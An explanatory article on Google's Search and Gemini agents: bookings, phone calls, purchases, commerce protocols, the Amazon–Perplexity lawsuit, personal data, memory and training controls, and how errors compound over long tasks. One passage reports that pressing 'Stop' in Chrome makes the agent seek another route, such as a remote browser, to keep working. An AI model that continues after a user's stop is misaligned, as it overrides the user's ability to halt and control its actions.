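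The user describes the tool, and Search writes the code for it using Antigravity and a Gemini model. In Google's example, someone who wants to get fit asks for a tracker, and Search builds one that draws on reviews, live maps and the local weather. The person then uses it week after week. Google also promised that Search would generate interactive pictures and simulations that each answer one question, such as how a watch works. Unlike these simulations, a tracker has to keep a record of what its user did last week.

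A program's state is the information it keeps between uses. In a conversation with an AI model, most of the state is in the messages. If a flat hunter rejected a flat on Tuesday because of road noise, the model has to find that fact in the text and take it into account the next time. A dashboard could store the state in a table with a row for each flat, showing the rent, the journey time, whether the user has viewed it, and the reason for any rejection. The user could see everything at a glance and correct a mistake by changing one entry.

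Google has not explained in detail how its mini apps will do this. A useful one would have to update live data without changing the user's own notes. For example, it should update the rent when the landlord lowers it, but keep the user's note about road noise.

A dashboard of this kind would work well with an information agent. The agent could add new flats to the table and, if the user rejected three because of noise, suggest avoiding main roads. Google announced the two features separately, however, and did not say that an agent could update a dashboard.

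Google said the mini apps would arrive "in the coming months", first for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. They do not appear to have been released by December 2026. Someone looking for a flat can have an agent watch for new listings for free, but still has to keep a separate list of which ones to view or rule out.

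## Agents that book, call and buy

An information agent can tell someone that a flat has come up in Leith, but the person still has to ring the letting agent to arrange a viewing. On 17 November 2026 Google released an agent in the Gemini app that can phone businesses and pay for things online, though it makes calls only in the United States. Search itself still leaves most of the final steps to the user.

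In an email to staff, Reid described Google's plan to move Search "from primarily finding to also doing", according to TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026). Acting for the user is riskier than finding information, because most errands eventually require somebody to commit the user, for example by confirming a table or letting a shop charge a card. Google's products differ mainly in who takes that step.

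### Booking through Search

Suppose someone in Boston wants a table for six on Friday at eight, at a Thai restaurant near the office. They type this into AI Mode, which checks several booking sites and lists restaurants with a free table and the times available. Each time has a link to the page where the user can book. For concert tickets, AI Mode also compares prices.

The user then follows a link to the provider's own site, confirms the booking and pays any deposit there. Google doesn't need a password or card number, and the user can see a wrong date on the booking page before it costs them anything.

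The agent reduces the work of searching. Someone comparing eight restaurants enters the date, time and party size once instead of up to eight times, though a table can still be taken between the agent's check and the user's click.

Google began testing restaurant bookings in AI Mode with US subscribers to its Ultra plan in August 2025, and opened them to everyone in the United States that November. The booking agent is the most limited of Google's agents that deal with businesses, and probably the hardest to misuse.

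### Calls to local businesses

Many small businesses do not publish their prices or free appointments, so an agent that only reads the web can't find this information. Since July 2025, people in the United States have been able to ask Search to phone businesses such as pet groomers and dry cleaners. The user answers a few questions about the job, an automated voice calls several businesses, and Google sends back a summary of their prices and availability. At launch, the feature only collected information, so the user still had to contact the chosen business.

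The agent in the Gemini app can also make appointments. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the app, tried it when a warning light came on in his family's 2019 Honda. He asked for an early Friday service appointment at one of the two nearest dealerships. The agent found their numbers on Google Maps and called both at once. After waiting on hold, it booked an appointment and added it to his calendar. This took less than five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

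At the start of the call, the agent told the dealership that it was an AI. Businesses can opt out of such calls. The dealership presumably took payment as usual when it serviced the car, so the call committed Woodward to a time but not a price.

Getting the user's consent is harder when an agent is phoning a business than when it is using a website. The agent can leave a checkout page open while the user decides, but a receptionist who has offered 8.30 on Friday will not wait ten minutes for an answer. So the user has to give most of the consent in advance, by saying which days are possible and the most they will pay. Woodward's request worked well because it was narrow and his calendar showed when he was free.

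Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that the agent must ask a person before it gives out payment or private account information. A restaurant that wants a card number to hold a table could therefore stop the call.

Calls are available across the United States except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026).

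### Purchases

In Woodward's other example, the agent bought a USB-C charger. It compared several models and asked him what wattage and colour he wanted. It found a discount code that saved $10, then checked out through Google Pay.

The user can set a hard spending limit in advance, and Google designed the agent to pause and ask for confirmation before critical steps such as clicking "Buy". The limit alone would not be enough, because an agent with a $40 limit could still buy a $25 charger that is too weak for the user's laptop. Only the confirmation gives the user a chance to notice the mistake before the purchase.

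The shop charges the user's card, much as in any other online sale. Google worked with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on digital tokens, which are numbers that stand in for the real card number. A token stolen from a shop would be much less useful to a thief than the real number. The buyer keeps any card points and purchase protection, and the receipt and tracking information go to Google Wallet.

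Rijo reported that payments began in the United States, but Google's announcement was vague about where they work. He also noted that the agent sometimes finds the product and fills in the forms but leaves the user to complete the sale. Bookings in Search work in a similar way.

In November 2025, Google introduced a narrower way of buying things through Search in the United States. A shopper tracks a product and sets a price. When the product drops to that price, Google notifies the shopper and, if the shopper confirms, buys it from the shop with Google Pay. The feature started with a few retailers, including Wayfair and Chewy. Because the shopper has already chosen the product, the agent decides much less than it did with Woodward's charger.

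In May 2026 Google also announced plans for a "Universal Cart", a single shopping cart that works across different merchants, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What Tasks can do that Search cannot

Google launched Tasks, the agent that called the dealerships, in May 2026 under the name Gemini Spark. At first, it worked mainly in Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Docs. It would "eventually" shop as well, according to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*.

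Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) lists the grocery service Instacart and the restaurant booking service OpenTable as added on 1 July, and the property site Zillow on 7 July. By November, users could link more than 50 outside apps, all off by default, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* that a "Task" button on the Gemini app's home screen replaced the Spark name in October. Tasks had been limited to paying subscribers until Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that they were free in the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and South Korea.

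Britain is not among them, so the flat hunter in Leith can't use the free version. In the summer, Google excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area even for subscribers to its most expensive plan.

The clearest difference between Tasks and Search is that an information agent in Search stops after sending a notification, while Tasks can change a calendar, reply to an email, edit a spreadsheet or cancel a meeting. In Google's example, a user asks in advance to hear about any flight delay, and the agent then reports the delay and proposes a new itinerary. In the United States, someone looking for a flat could in principle have Tasks watch for new listings, compare viewing times with their calendar, and ring the letting agent.

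The agent can also work through the user's records. When Woodward received a surprise electricity bill of $389, the agent went through his past statements and attributed the cost to the heat pump, which was switching on at about four in the afternoon, when electricity was most expensive.

Tasks is closer to an agent manager than anything in Search. Each task has what Google calls a "task thread", with a panel that shows the completed, current and planned steps and the files the agent has read or changed. The user can type a new instruction in the thread or take control of the agent's browser. Up to 15 tasks can run at once, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a help page written before the name changed.

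If 15 errands each need two one-minute confirmations, the user spends half an hour confirming them, and any errand the user hasn't confirmed has to wait.

If the user presses "Stop" while the agent is browsing in Chrome, the agent tries to find another way to continue, which may mean opening a different browser on Google's computers. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a separate "Stop" in the Spark text box. Someone who sees an agent about to order the wrong thing might easily press the first button and assume the order is cancelled.

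### Clicking through a shop's pages

An agent can interact with a shop by operating its website as a person would, or by exchanging messages with the shop's computers in an agreed format called an agent protocol.

Consider the charger again, bought through the shop's pages. The help page for Spark describes the start and the end of such a purchase:

1. The agent chooses which sites to use and shows the user its plan. The user confirms that it may browse, and may have to approve the personal details it will share.
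2. It opens a shop, searches for chargers, reads the results and puts one in the basket. After each click it has to look at the page again, because the shop may have opened a pop-up or run out of the black version.
3. It fills in the delivery details. If the shop wants a password, the agent may stop and ask the user to take over the browser.
4. At the checkout it asks for confirmation. The help page told users to enter their card details themselves, directly on the shop's page, whereas by November the agent could pay with a token on supported cards.

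The agent can use either Chrome on the user's own computer or a remote browser on Google's machines. In the user's Chrome, it can reach every site where the user is already signed in and, with permission, use saved passwords, but the computer has to stay on. The remote browser keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, but it stops when a site asks for a login. Google saves login details from remote sessions for next time unless the user deletes them.

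In February 2026, Google previewed an agent that operates Android apps on the screen (*Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*, 2026). Users can ask it to get them a ride home or repeat their last meal order, and keep using the phone while it works. It works in selected apps on Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones, and only in the United States and South Korea, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

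The main advantage of having an agent click through a website is that the shop doesn't have to do anything. The agent might be able to use any page that a person can, including a small hardware shop's site that nobody has updated in years.

The disadvantage is that a purchase has many steps, and each can go wrong. If buying the charger takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 82% of the time:

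chance of no mistakes = 0.99²⁰ = 0.82

Good agents catch many of their own mistakes. If this one notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of success rises to 98%. Checking its own work may therefore help an agent more than clicking more accurately. Even at 98%, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of 15 such errands fails.

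Google does not appear to have published how often Tasks completes an errand. Woodward acknowledged that testing had not eliminated every mistake and asked users to report problems with a thumbs-down.

A published success rate would mean little without a description of the errands tested. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue and colleagues gave web agents 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of them, although OpenAI had reported 87% for the same agent on an older and easier set of tasks. The 26-point gap came entirely from the choice of tasks and how they were scored. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure is a good guide to how well Tasks works. For a shopper, the most useful figure would be the share of purchases in which the right product arrived at the right price, which a test that stops at the checkout page can't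 measure.

### Buying through a protocol

With a protocol, the agent exchanges structured messages with the shop's system, so it doesn't have to find the "add to basket" button. It requests black 65-watt chargers that can arrive by Thursday, and the system returns matching products with their prices and stock. The agent picks one and sends the delivery address. The shop replies with the exact total, including tax and postage, which the agent shows to the user. Once the user approves, the agent passes on the payment, and the shop confirms the order.

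Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for shopping by AI agents in January 2026. It covers finding a product, buying it and getting support afterwards, and it works with three other protocols, according to the software company Beam AI. Google has also helped to develop WebMCP, a separate proposal for ordinary web pages. In a speech to retailers, published as *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail*, Pichai called himself an indecisive shopper and said he looked forward to agents helping him decide.

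| Protocol | What it standardizes | Its part in buying the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Requests and replies between an agent and a shop | Product details, total price, order and any return |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Starting, authorizing and completing a payment | Evidence that the buyer approved the purchase |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Messages between agents from different companies | Lets the buyer's agent question a shop's own sales agent |
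| Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | A model's access to tools and data | Lets the agent use the shop's catalogue as a tool |
| WebMCP | Functions that a web page offers to an agent in the browser | Gives the agent an "add to basket" command in place of a button |

The payment protocol addresses a problem that clicking alone doesn't solve. When a person buys something online, the bank assumes that whoever entered the card details meant to buy it. If an agent enters them to buy a charger, the buyer might later say they asked for a different one, and the bank would have no record of the request.

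Google launched AP2 in September 2025, and it works with agents built on any large language model, according to *Agents of Commerce*. It uses signed digital records called mandates. One kind records what the user asked for and any limits, such as a maximum price. Another records the exact basket the user approved. The signatures reveal any later change, so the shop and the bank can check whether the agent bought what the user agreed to.

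A user can also sign a mandate in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 as soon as they go on sale. The agent can then act while the user is asleep, but the user has to think of every important condition beforehand. If they forget to exclude seats with a blocked view, they have formally authorized the agent to buy them.

Tasks already uses AP2, the payment protocol, for purchases. In November, Google said it would integrate UCP, the shopping protocol, into Gemini next, so Woodward's agent probably did not use UCP to choose and order his charger.

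Pichai expects agents to both click through web pages and use protocols. In October 2026, he said that protocols scale better but will take longer to develop (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says AI Agents Will Click Through Pages And Use Protocols*).

Shared protocols scale because each shop and each agent company builds only one connection. If ten companies make shopping agents and 1,000 shops connect separately to each, they need 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, they need 1,010. An agent that uses a protocol is also unaffected when a shop redesigns its pages, and it needs fewer steps, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

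But a protocol only helps shoppers once the shops they like adopt it. Large retailers have engineers who can do this, and a small shop may get it from the company that runs its online store. A plumber with a phone number and a one-page website may never adopt it. Phone calls will probably remain the best way to reach a business like that, which may be why Google has put so much work into them.

A single purchase can also use both routes. An agent might find a charger by clicking through a shop's pages and then pay with AP2.

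### Shops and websites that turn agents away

Even a capable shopping agent needs shops that are willing to deal with it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' accounts without permission and was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

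The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explained in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when an agent shops there. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization.

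Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The agent takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded from this that the agent is a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

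The appeals court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

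Google was not a party, but the court's reasoning applies more readily to some of its agents than to others. When Tasks works in Chrome on the user's computer, it operates much like Comet. But when it uses the remote browser, a Google machine requests the shop's pages, perhaps while the user's laptop is shut. The court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers did not make such requests, so a shop suing Google could argue that the ruling does not cover remote browsers. No court seems to have decided the point.

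The ruling also leaves shops with other defences. It concerned a temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and the decision does not require it to make its site work for agents. By November Amazon was blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from shopping there, and United Airlines had announced a policy restricting agents' access to its platform, according to Steele.

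Shops have commercial reasons to refuse agents, which see no advertisements and make no impulse purchases. They also have practical reasons, since they have to handle the return if an agent orders the wrong size. A site that can't tell an agent from a thief with a stolen password may have to treat both with suspicion. Signed mandates could help sites tell them apart by providing evidence that a real customer approved the sale.

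Google has so far responded by negotiating. It lets businesses opt out of calls, and it said in November that it was working with major websites and security companies to help the web adapt to personal assistants. Until more websites agree, an agent looking for the cheapest charger can compare only the shops that let it in. If a shop that blocks agents has the lowest price, the user may never find out unless the agent lists the shops it could not check.

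## Where the manager sits among Google's products and what it knows about the user

Google has put its agents in two products. Information agents are part of Search, while Tasks, which can phone a garage or buy a charger, is part of the Gemini app. Someone who uses both has to check two lists. In April Pichai said that Search would be the agent manager. By October he was talking about agents that work across all of Google's products, so the manager could turn out to be Search, Gemini or something they share.

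Where the manager sits among Google's products affects how much information it has about the user. Search has traditionally used a query, a location and a record of past searches. An agent that also works in Gmail, Drive and Android could have information about when the user's lease ends, what they earn and whom they write to.

### From Search to an "agentic layer"

In April Pichai expected Search and Gemini to overlap in some ways and diverge in others. Over the next few months he mostly talked about the parts of Search coming together. By June he was comfortable with AI Mode replacing classic Search, according to *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Is OK With AI Mode Replacing Classic Search* (Montti, 2026). In July he told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that people were adopting "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode.

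On the next call, in late October, he added traditional Search to that list, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript. He also said people's queries were getting longer and more personal. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described the three as becoming one product.

All of that happens inside Search, but on 22 October Montti reported that Pichai saw the future of Search as a layer of agents uniting it with Google's other AI products. According to TechSpot, Pichai said on the earnings call, "Agents will operate as a unifying layer across our products." He expected them to spread from Search and the Gemini app to Chrome, Android and Google's office suite, Workspace.

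In software, a layer is shared by several products. Google's sign-in already works this way, since one account opens Gmail, YouTube and Maps. If agents did too, someone could start a flat-hunting agent in Search, read its alerts in Gmail and stop it from Chrome. Search would then be one of several products that manage agents.

This doesn't strictly contradict what Pichai said in April, because two apps can share agents and still look and behave differently. But his emphasis changed. In April he described Search as the manager, and in October as one of several places where people would encounter the same agents. The headline of Montti's article describes Search as "absorbed" into the layer, which is a stronger claim than anything in Pichai's remark to investors.

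Gemini is becoming an agent faster than Search is. In September, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) covered an interview in which the head of Google DeepMind described Gemini's change. In October, Google gave businesses the Gemini Agent, an always-on assistant. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) compared it to a colleague with its own Gmail account. An employee gives it a goal, and it plans the steps and chooses the tools.

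Pichai promised consumers the same experience by the end of 2026, starting with the Gemini app's billion users, according to Europa Press' *Google prepara una experiencia de agentes unificados para los consumidores* (2026). Google made Tasks free in six countries about three weeks later, which may have been part of that promise. He chose to start with Gemini rather than Search, which he had called an agent manager in April.

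### How Search and Gemini are growing together

Google has connected its products in small steps. In January 2026 it began letting people ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview, which takes them into AI Mode. A person can now start with an ordinary search, read a summary and end up in a long conversation without choosing AI Mode first.

In November Google announced a homepage sidebar that lets users resume earlier conversations with AI Mode. TechSpot called it one of the biggest changes to the page in years. The sidebar is the part of Search that looks most like Antigravity.

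Each information agent has its own conversation in AI Mode, so the sidebar should make agents easier to find. A manager also needs to let someone with six agents running see at a glance which have found something and which have stopped to ask a question. The progress panel in Tasks comes closer to that than the sidebar does.

Google said that AI Mode and the Gemini app would soon share more information about users' searches, which could save people from repeating themselves. Without this, someone looking for a flat who has told AI Mode about their budget and their dislike of traffic noise may have to explain both again before Gemini can ring a letting agent.

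People search for things they would tell few others about, such as a debt or a rash. Until recently, such a search produced a page of results and an entry in their history. If sharing lets Gemini use it too, the search might affect what an agent writes in an email a month later.

### The case for an agent outside Search

In April, Gil had raised a different possibility with Pichai, that a personal agent would replace the search box as the interface. Google's layer would be one version of this, but another company could equally provide the agent.

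Suppose the flat hunter uses OpenClaw, the agent that people run themselves. It reads their Microsoft email and their messages to a future flatmate. It queries two search engines, one of them Google, and three property sites, compares the results and sends a shortlist. Google Search supplied some of the results, but the person never opened it, and the agent could replace it with another search engine without them noticing.

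Some evidence supports this view. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified in the US antitrust case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time. He attributed the fall to people using AI. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

Google's later figures support its side of that argument. In October 2026 Pichai reported the fastest growth in queries in five years, according to Europa Press. So AI has not stopped people from using Google Search so far. But the figure covers all kinds of queries, most of them presumably quick questions, and people could keep asking Google those while giving longer jobs to another company's agent.

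An outside agent also needs good search results. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case, ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, and to supply them with search results for a time. Google appealed in January 2026.

Pichai's answer to the competition, as he told investors in October, is that people already trust Google's products and already have their context there. That gives Google a head start with someone who has used Gmail, Photos and Maps for 15 years, but a much smaller one with someone who has an iPhone and a Microsoft mailbox. An outside agent can also read Gmail if the user lets it, so Google's advantage is mostly convenience, since the user has nothing to install and no new company to trust with their mail.

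### Reid's plan for a "personal knowledge agent"

In October Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, gave some employees a roadmap for 2027 and beyond. Business Insider obtained it and published extracts at the end of November. Reid aimed to turn Search into a "personal knowledge agent" that combines a search engine, a chatbot and an assistant. She described the same ambition in a separate email to staff about moving Search from finding to doing.

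According to TechSpot, the plan for Search requires models that are better at reasoning and planning. It also requires sources that have been hard to get, such as textbooks and expert medical material, and information about the user's favourite sources, subscriptions, outside apps, interests and current projects.

*Google wants to transform Search into a proactive ‘personal knowledge agent’* (McNeal, 2026) quotes this line from Google's roadmap: "We cannot build the most personal knowledge agent without knowing you extremely well." The article also reports that Google wanted people to bring Search their more personal questions about life.

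They also wanted Search to have enough information about people's projects to keep them up to date "without you having to do any work at all". In Pichai's agent manager, a person starts several tasks and follows them, whereas Reid's version of Search would infer what the person cares about and start by itself.

This could be a relief for the flat hunter. Search might find the lease in Drive, see that it ends in March and begin watching for flats in January. But the user would no longer have a written request to check the agent's work against. Someone who asks for two bedrooms and gets one can easily see the mistake, but if Search infers that they want to stay in the same neighbourhood, they may never learn that it made that assumption or that it left out better flats two miles away.

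Google also planned to rebuild Discover, the feed of articles in its mobile app, around AI so that people could follow a subject "even if no one has written about the topic before". The feed could presumably do this by combining public data, for instance to report that rents on one street have risen, but readers would then have no article to compare the report with. Reid was aware that some people would not welcome more of this, and her email mentioned "shifting user sentiment" and fatigue with low-quality content.

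The roadmap treats Google's mobile apps as the "flagship" products for the agent, in the hope that it would appeal to young people around the world. So even the head of Search was planning an agent that people would use mainly in an app, where Google can send notifications and see more of what the user is doing than in a browser.

Google refused to comment to Business Insider on its internal roadmap, according to *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* (Schwartz, 2026). The plan is therefore public only through quotations, and Google could change it without announcing the change. Schwartz's headline gives 2027 as the year of the transformation, but the roadmap contains no launch date or release schedule, as EconoTimes noted in *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026). The roadmap is best read as a statement of what the Search team intends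 to work on from 2027.

Much of it matches what Google has said or done publicly. Pichai had already described agents working across products, Tasks acts for its users, and AI Mode draws on personal data. The reinvention of Discover and a Search that needs no instructions go further than anything Google has released.

### How an email ends up in an answer

Schwartz thought the plan sounded a lot like Personal Intelligence, the setting that lets Google's AI draw on a user's connected apps. Google introduced it in January 2026, first in the Gemini app and then in AI Mode. AI Mode could use Gmail and Photos at first, and in November Google said people could also connect Wallet and Drive. At launch, the setting was off by default.

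Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, gave an example at the time. He was queueing at a tyre shop and did not know the tyre size for his family's Honda. Gemini found the size and recommended tyres that suited the road trips in his photos. Any chatbot could have looked up a tyre size, but Gemini also read the car's number plate from a picture, so he did not have to leave the queue to look at the car.

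An AI model can't read all of a user's personal data each time they ask a question. A mailbox with 40,000 emails of 250 words each holds 10 million words. A model that can take in 750,000 words at once could read less than 8% of it, and processing that much for every query would be slow and expensive. Systems of this kind therefore search the data first and give the model only a few results.

Suppose someone asks, "When do I have to be out of my flat?" The system first has to determine that the answer isn't on the web. It then searches the connected apps for words and ideas related to a lease. It might find the tenancy agreement in Drive and two emails from the landlord. The model processes these with the question and answers that the lease ends on 31 March.

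The answer depends heavily on which document the search finds. If Drive contains last year's agreement as well as this year's, the system may pick the wrong one, and the model will give the wrong date in equally confident wording. A link to the document helps, because the user can open it and see the year. But when an agent uses the date for its own planning, nobody may check the document, and the agent could spend two months looking for flats that become free at the wrong time.

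Mistakes about a person's character or circumstances are harder to check than wrong dates. Google warned at the launch that Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user is there for a son who plays. It also warned that Gemini could misjudge changes in relationships, such as a divorce. Someone recently separated might get suggestions for an anniversary trip.

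The user can correct such a mistake in a conversation by typing that they don't like golf, but when an agent works in the background, the mistake might only show up as a slightly odd choice of hotel.

### What one thread should know about another

Keeping threads separate stops the search for a birthday present from cluttering the search for a flat. But some facts are relevant to several threads. If the user tells one agent that they have accepted a job in Glasgow, the agent looking for flats in Edinburgh should get that information too.

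Assistants handle this with memory, which is facts or summaries that the system carries from one conversation to the next. In August 2025 Google let the Gemini app use past conversations to personalize its replies. The feature was on by default, but users could turn it off. Google also added temporary chats, which stay out of the history and do not affect later replies.

Switching memory on or off for everything is a crude choice for someone with many agents. The user may want the flat hunt to know their salary but not their medical questions, and may want neither to reach an agent that writes to strangers. With 15 tasks, the maximum that Tasks can run at once, information could pass between them in 210 different ways:

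number of paths = 15 × 14 = 210

Nobody will set 210 permissions. It is simpler to group conversations into projects, as Antigravity does. A consumer version could have one group for the house move and another for health, with memory shared only within each group. A person would then make two or three decisions, most of them obvious. The agents would miss some useful connections, such as that a bad knee rules out a fourth-floor flat, but the user could mention the knee in a sentence.

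The planned sharing between AI Mode and Gemini makes such boundaries more important, because information could then move between products as well as between threads. Users would also need to know whether deleting a conversation in AI Mode removes the information Gemini has kept from it.

### History, deletion and AI training

Information about a user can sit in several places at once, and deleting it from one does not necessarily remove it from the others. For the flat hunter, it might look like this:

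| Where the information is | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A connected app | The lease in Google Drive | Disconnect the app so that AI Mode stops looking there |
| A conversation | "No main roads", typed on Tuesday | Delete the conversation |
| Memory shared between conversations | A note that the user dislikes noise | Correct it, or turn memory off |
| A trained AI model | Patterns learned from many people's searches | Opt out of future training |

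If AI Mode quotes a lease from the user's Drive and the user later disconnects Drive, the quotation may still be in the conversation. Training is the hardest to reverse, because nobody can delete one person's searches from a finished model the way they would delete a row from a table.

Earlier in 2026, Google could train AI models on people's activity in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, News and Translate unless they turned off their search history entirely, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. TechCrunch called this an "all-or-nothing choice".

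It was a particularly bad choice for anyone using information agents, which are harder to manage with history turned off.

On 30 November Google reversed the policy. It announced the new setting in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). The setting will let people keep their history and opt out of training on their future activity. The Gemini app is getting a similar option for chats, according to McNeal's *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (2026). Google gave no reason for the change. News of Reid's roadmap spread the same day, but Google must have started preparing a worldwide setting before then.

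The control covers only future activity, and Google is releasing it over several months, so many people did not yet have it in early December. It also does not reduce what Google stores or what its agents use to personalize their work. A person can opt out of training and still have an assistant that draws on a great deal of information about them, and Google would probably like most people to choose that combination.

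*Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History* (Schwartz, 2026) includes a picture of what Schwartz believed was the new opt-out setting. Its label refers to reviewing "saved media" for training, which sounds narrower than a person's whole search history. If this is a separate control, someone could untick it and wrongly assume that Google no longer trains on their searches.

### Objections and the rules on combining data

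Google usually responds to privacy concerns by saying that the user is in control. At the January launch, it stressed that connecting apps was optional and that it did not train its models directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or photo library. It did train on prompts and the AI's responses, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal details.

The distinction is reasonable, but much depends on the filter. If a user asks when their lease ends and the response quotes the landlord's email, the response now contains part of the inbox. A name and address are fairly easy to remove, but it is much harder to remove everything that could identify a person from a story about their divorce.

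Letting an AI read a user's email also affects the privacy of people who never agreed to it, such as a landlord or a flatmate who wrote about losing a job. Few people mind that spam filters have read everyone's mail for decades. Unlike a spam filter, though, the AI could bring up the flatmate's finances when the user asks how much rent the two of them can afford.

Some critics doubt that the switches work as people expect. In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay about $425 million for collecting data about people's app use after they had turned off a tracking setting. Google said the verdict rested on a misunderstanding of how its products work, that it honours people's choices, and that it would appeal. The case concerned older products, but an agent manager would rely on many more such settings.

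Another worry is competition, because an agent that has spent two years learning someone's habits is hard to leave when a rival would have to start from nothing. The promise that Search will improve with use is attractive to users for the same reason that it discourages competitors. The European Union's Digital Markets Act partly addresses this by requiring the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere. It is less clear whether that would include the conclusions an agent has drawn about its user, which may be the most valuable part.

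The same law bars Google from combining personal data from Search with data from its other services unless the user consents, and Google must offer those who refuse an equivalent but less personalized service. Since early 2024 Google has let people in the EU choose which of its main services to link. An agent that uses a person's searches to write their emails would need that kind of permission. The rules may partly explain why Google kept Tasks out of the European Economic Area, though they can't explain why it also left out Britain and Switzerland.

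In October 2025, Britain's competition regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose special rules. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being, and the regulator said it would keep that exclusion under review. A flat hunt that began in AI Mode and ended with Gemini phoning the letting agent would be only partly covered.

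## Errors and attacks when agents work unattended

When Google ranks a useless page first, the user notices within seconds and clicks another link. An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to arrange a house move, and the agent misreads the end of the lease as 13 March instead of 31 March. It books a van for the 13th, ends the broadband contract that week and asks the new landlord for early keys. These steps are all consistent with the wrong date, so the agent has no reason to stop, and the user may see only a message confirming the move.

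Someone doing these errands in person would probably have noticed the date while talking to the van company. With an agent, the user may not notice until three bookings have to be undone.

### How small errors add up over a long task

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an 82% chance of buying a charger in 20 steps without a mistake. At 98% per step the chance is much lower, if mistakes are independent of each other and the agent never repairs one:

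chance that the thread succeeds = 0.98²⁰ = 0.67

About three threads in ten fail, and someone running ten threads has a 2% chance that all of them succeed. For 95% of threads to succeed, the agent would have to get 99.7% of its steps right.

Repairing nine out of ten mistakes would raise the success rate to 96%, but the agent needs something to check its work against. It can compare a van booking with the date in the lease, but if it misread that date, the wrong booking will pass the check.

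The agent can also retry after a failure. One retry would raise the success rate from 67% to 89%, and two would raise it to 96%, provided the agent detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, one retry would raise the rate to just 78%. Retrying is riskier for errands than for research, because an agent that has ordered the wrong charger must cancel that order before it tries again, or the user will end up with two chargers.

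These figures change if mistakes bunch together. An agent running 50 threads of 20 steps each might get 20 of the 1,000 steps wrong. If all 20 mistakes fall in one thread, perhaps because the agent cannot use a particular website, the other 49 threads (98%) succeed. If each mistake falls in a different thread, only 30 threads (60%) succeed. Bunching therefore lets more threads succeed, but it makes retries much less useful, because an agent that could not use a website the first time will probably fail there again.

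*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the example of a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in about 20% of its attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight attempts on about 23 tasks, but it did so on 83. A retry could have helped only on the 35 tasks with mixed results. Google's agents are far more capable, so they will fail less often, but their failures may also be concentrated on particular tasks.

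*CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, gave a strong model and two weaker ones ten attempts each at 45 tasks. The success of the strong model, GPT-6 Astra, barely depended on the number of attempts. The weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to it when one success in five attempts was enough, but fell far behind when all five had to succeed. Retries can help models like these, as long as someone or something can tell which attempt was right.

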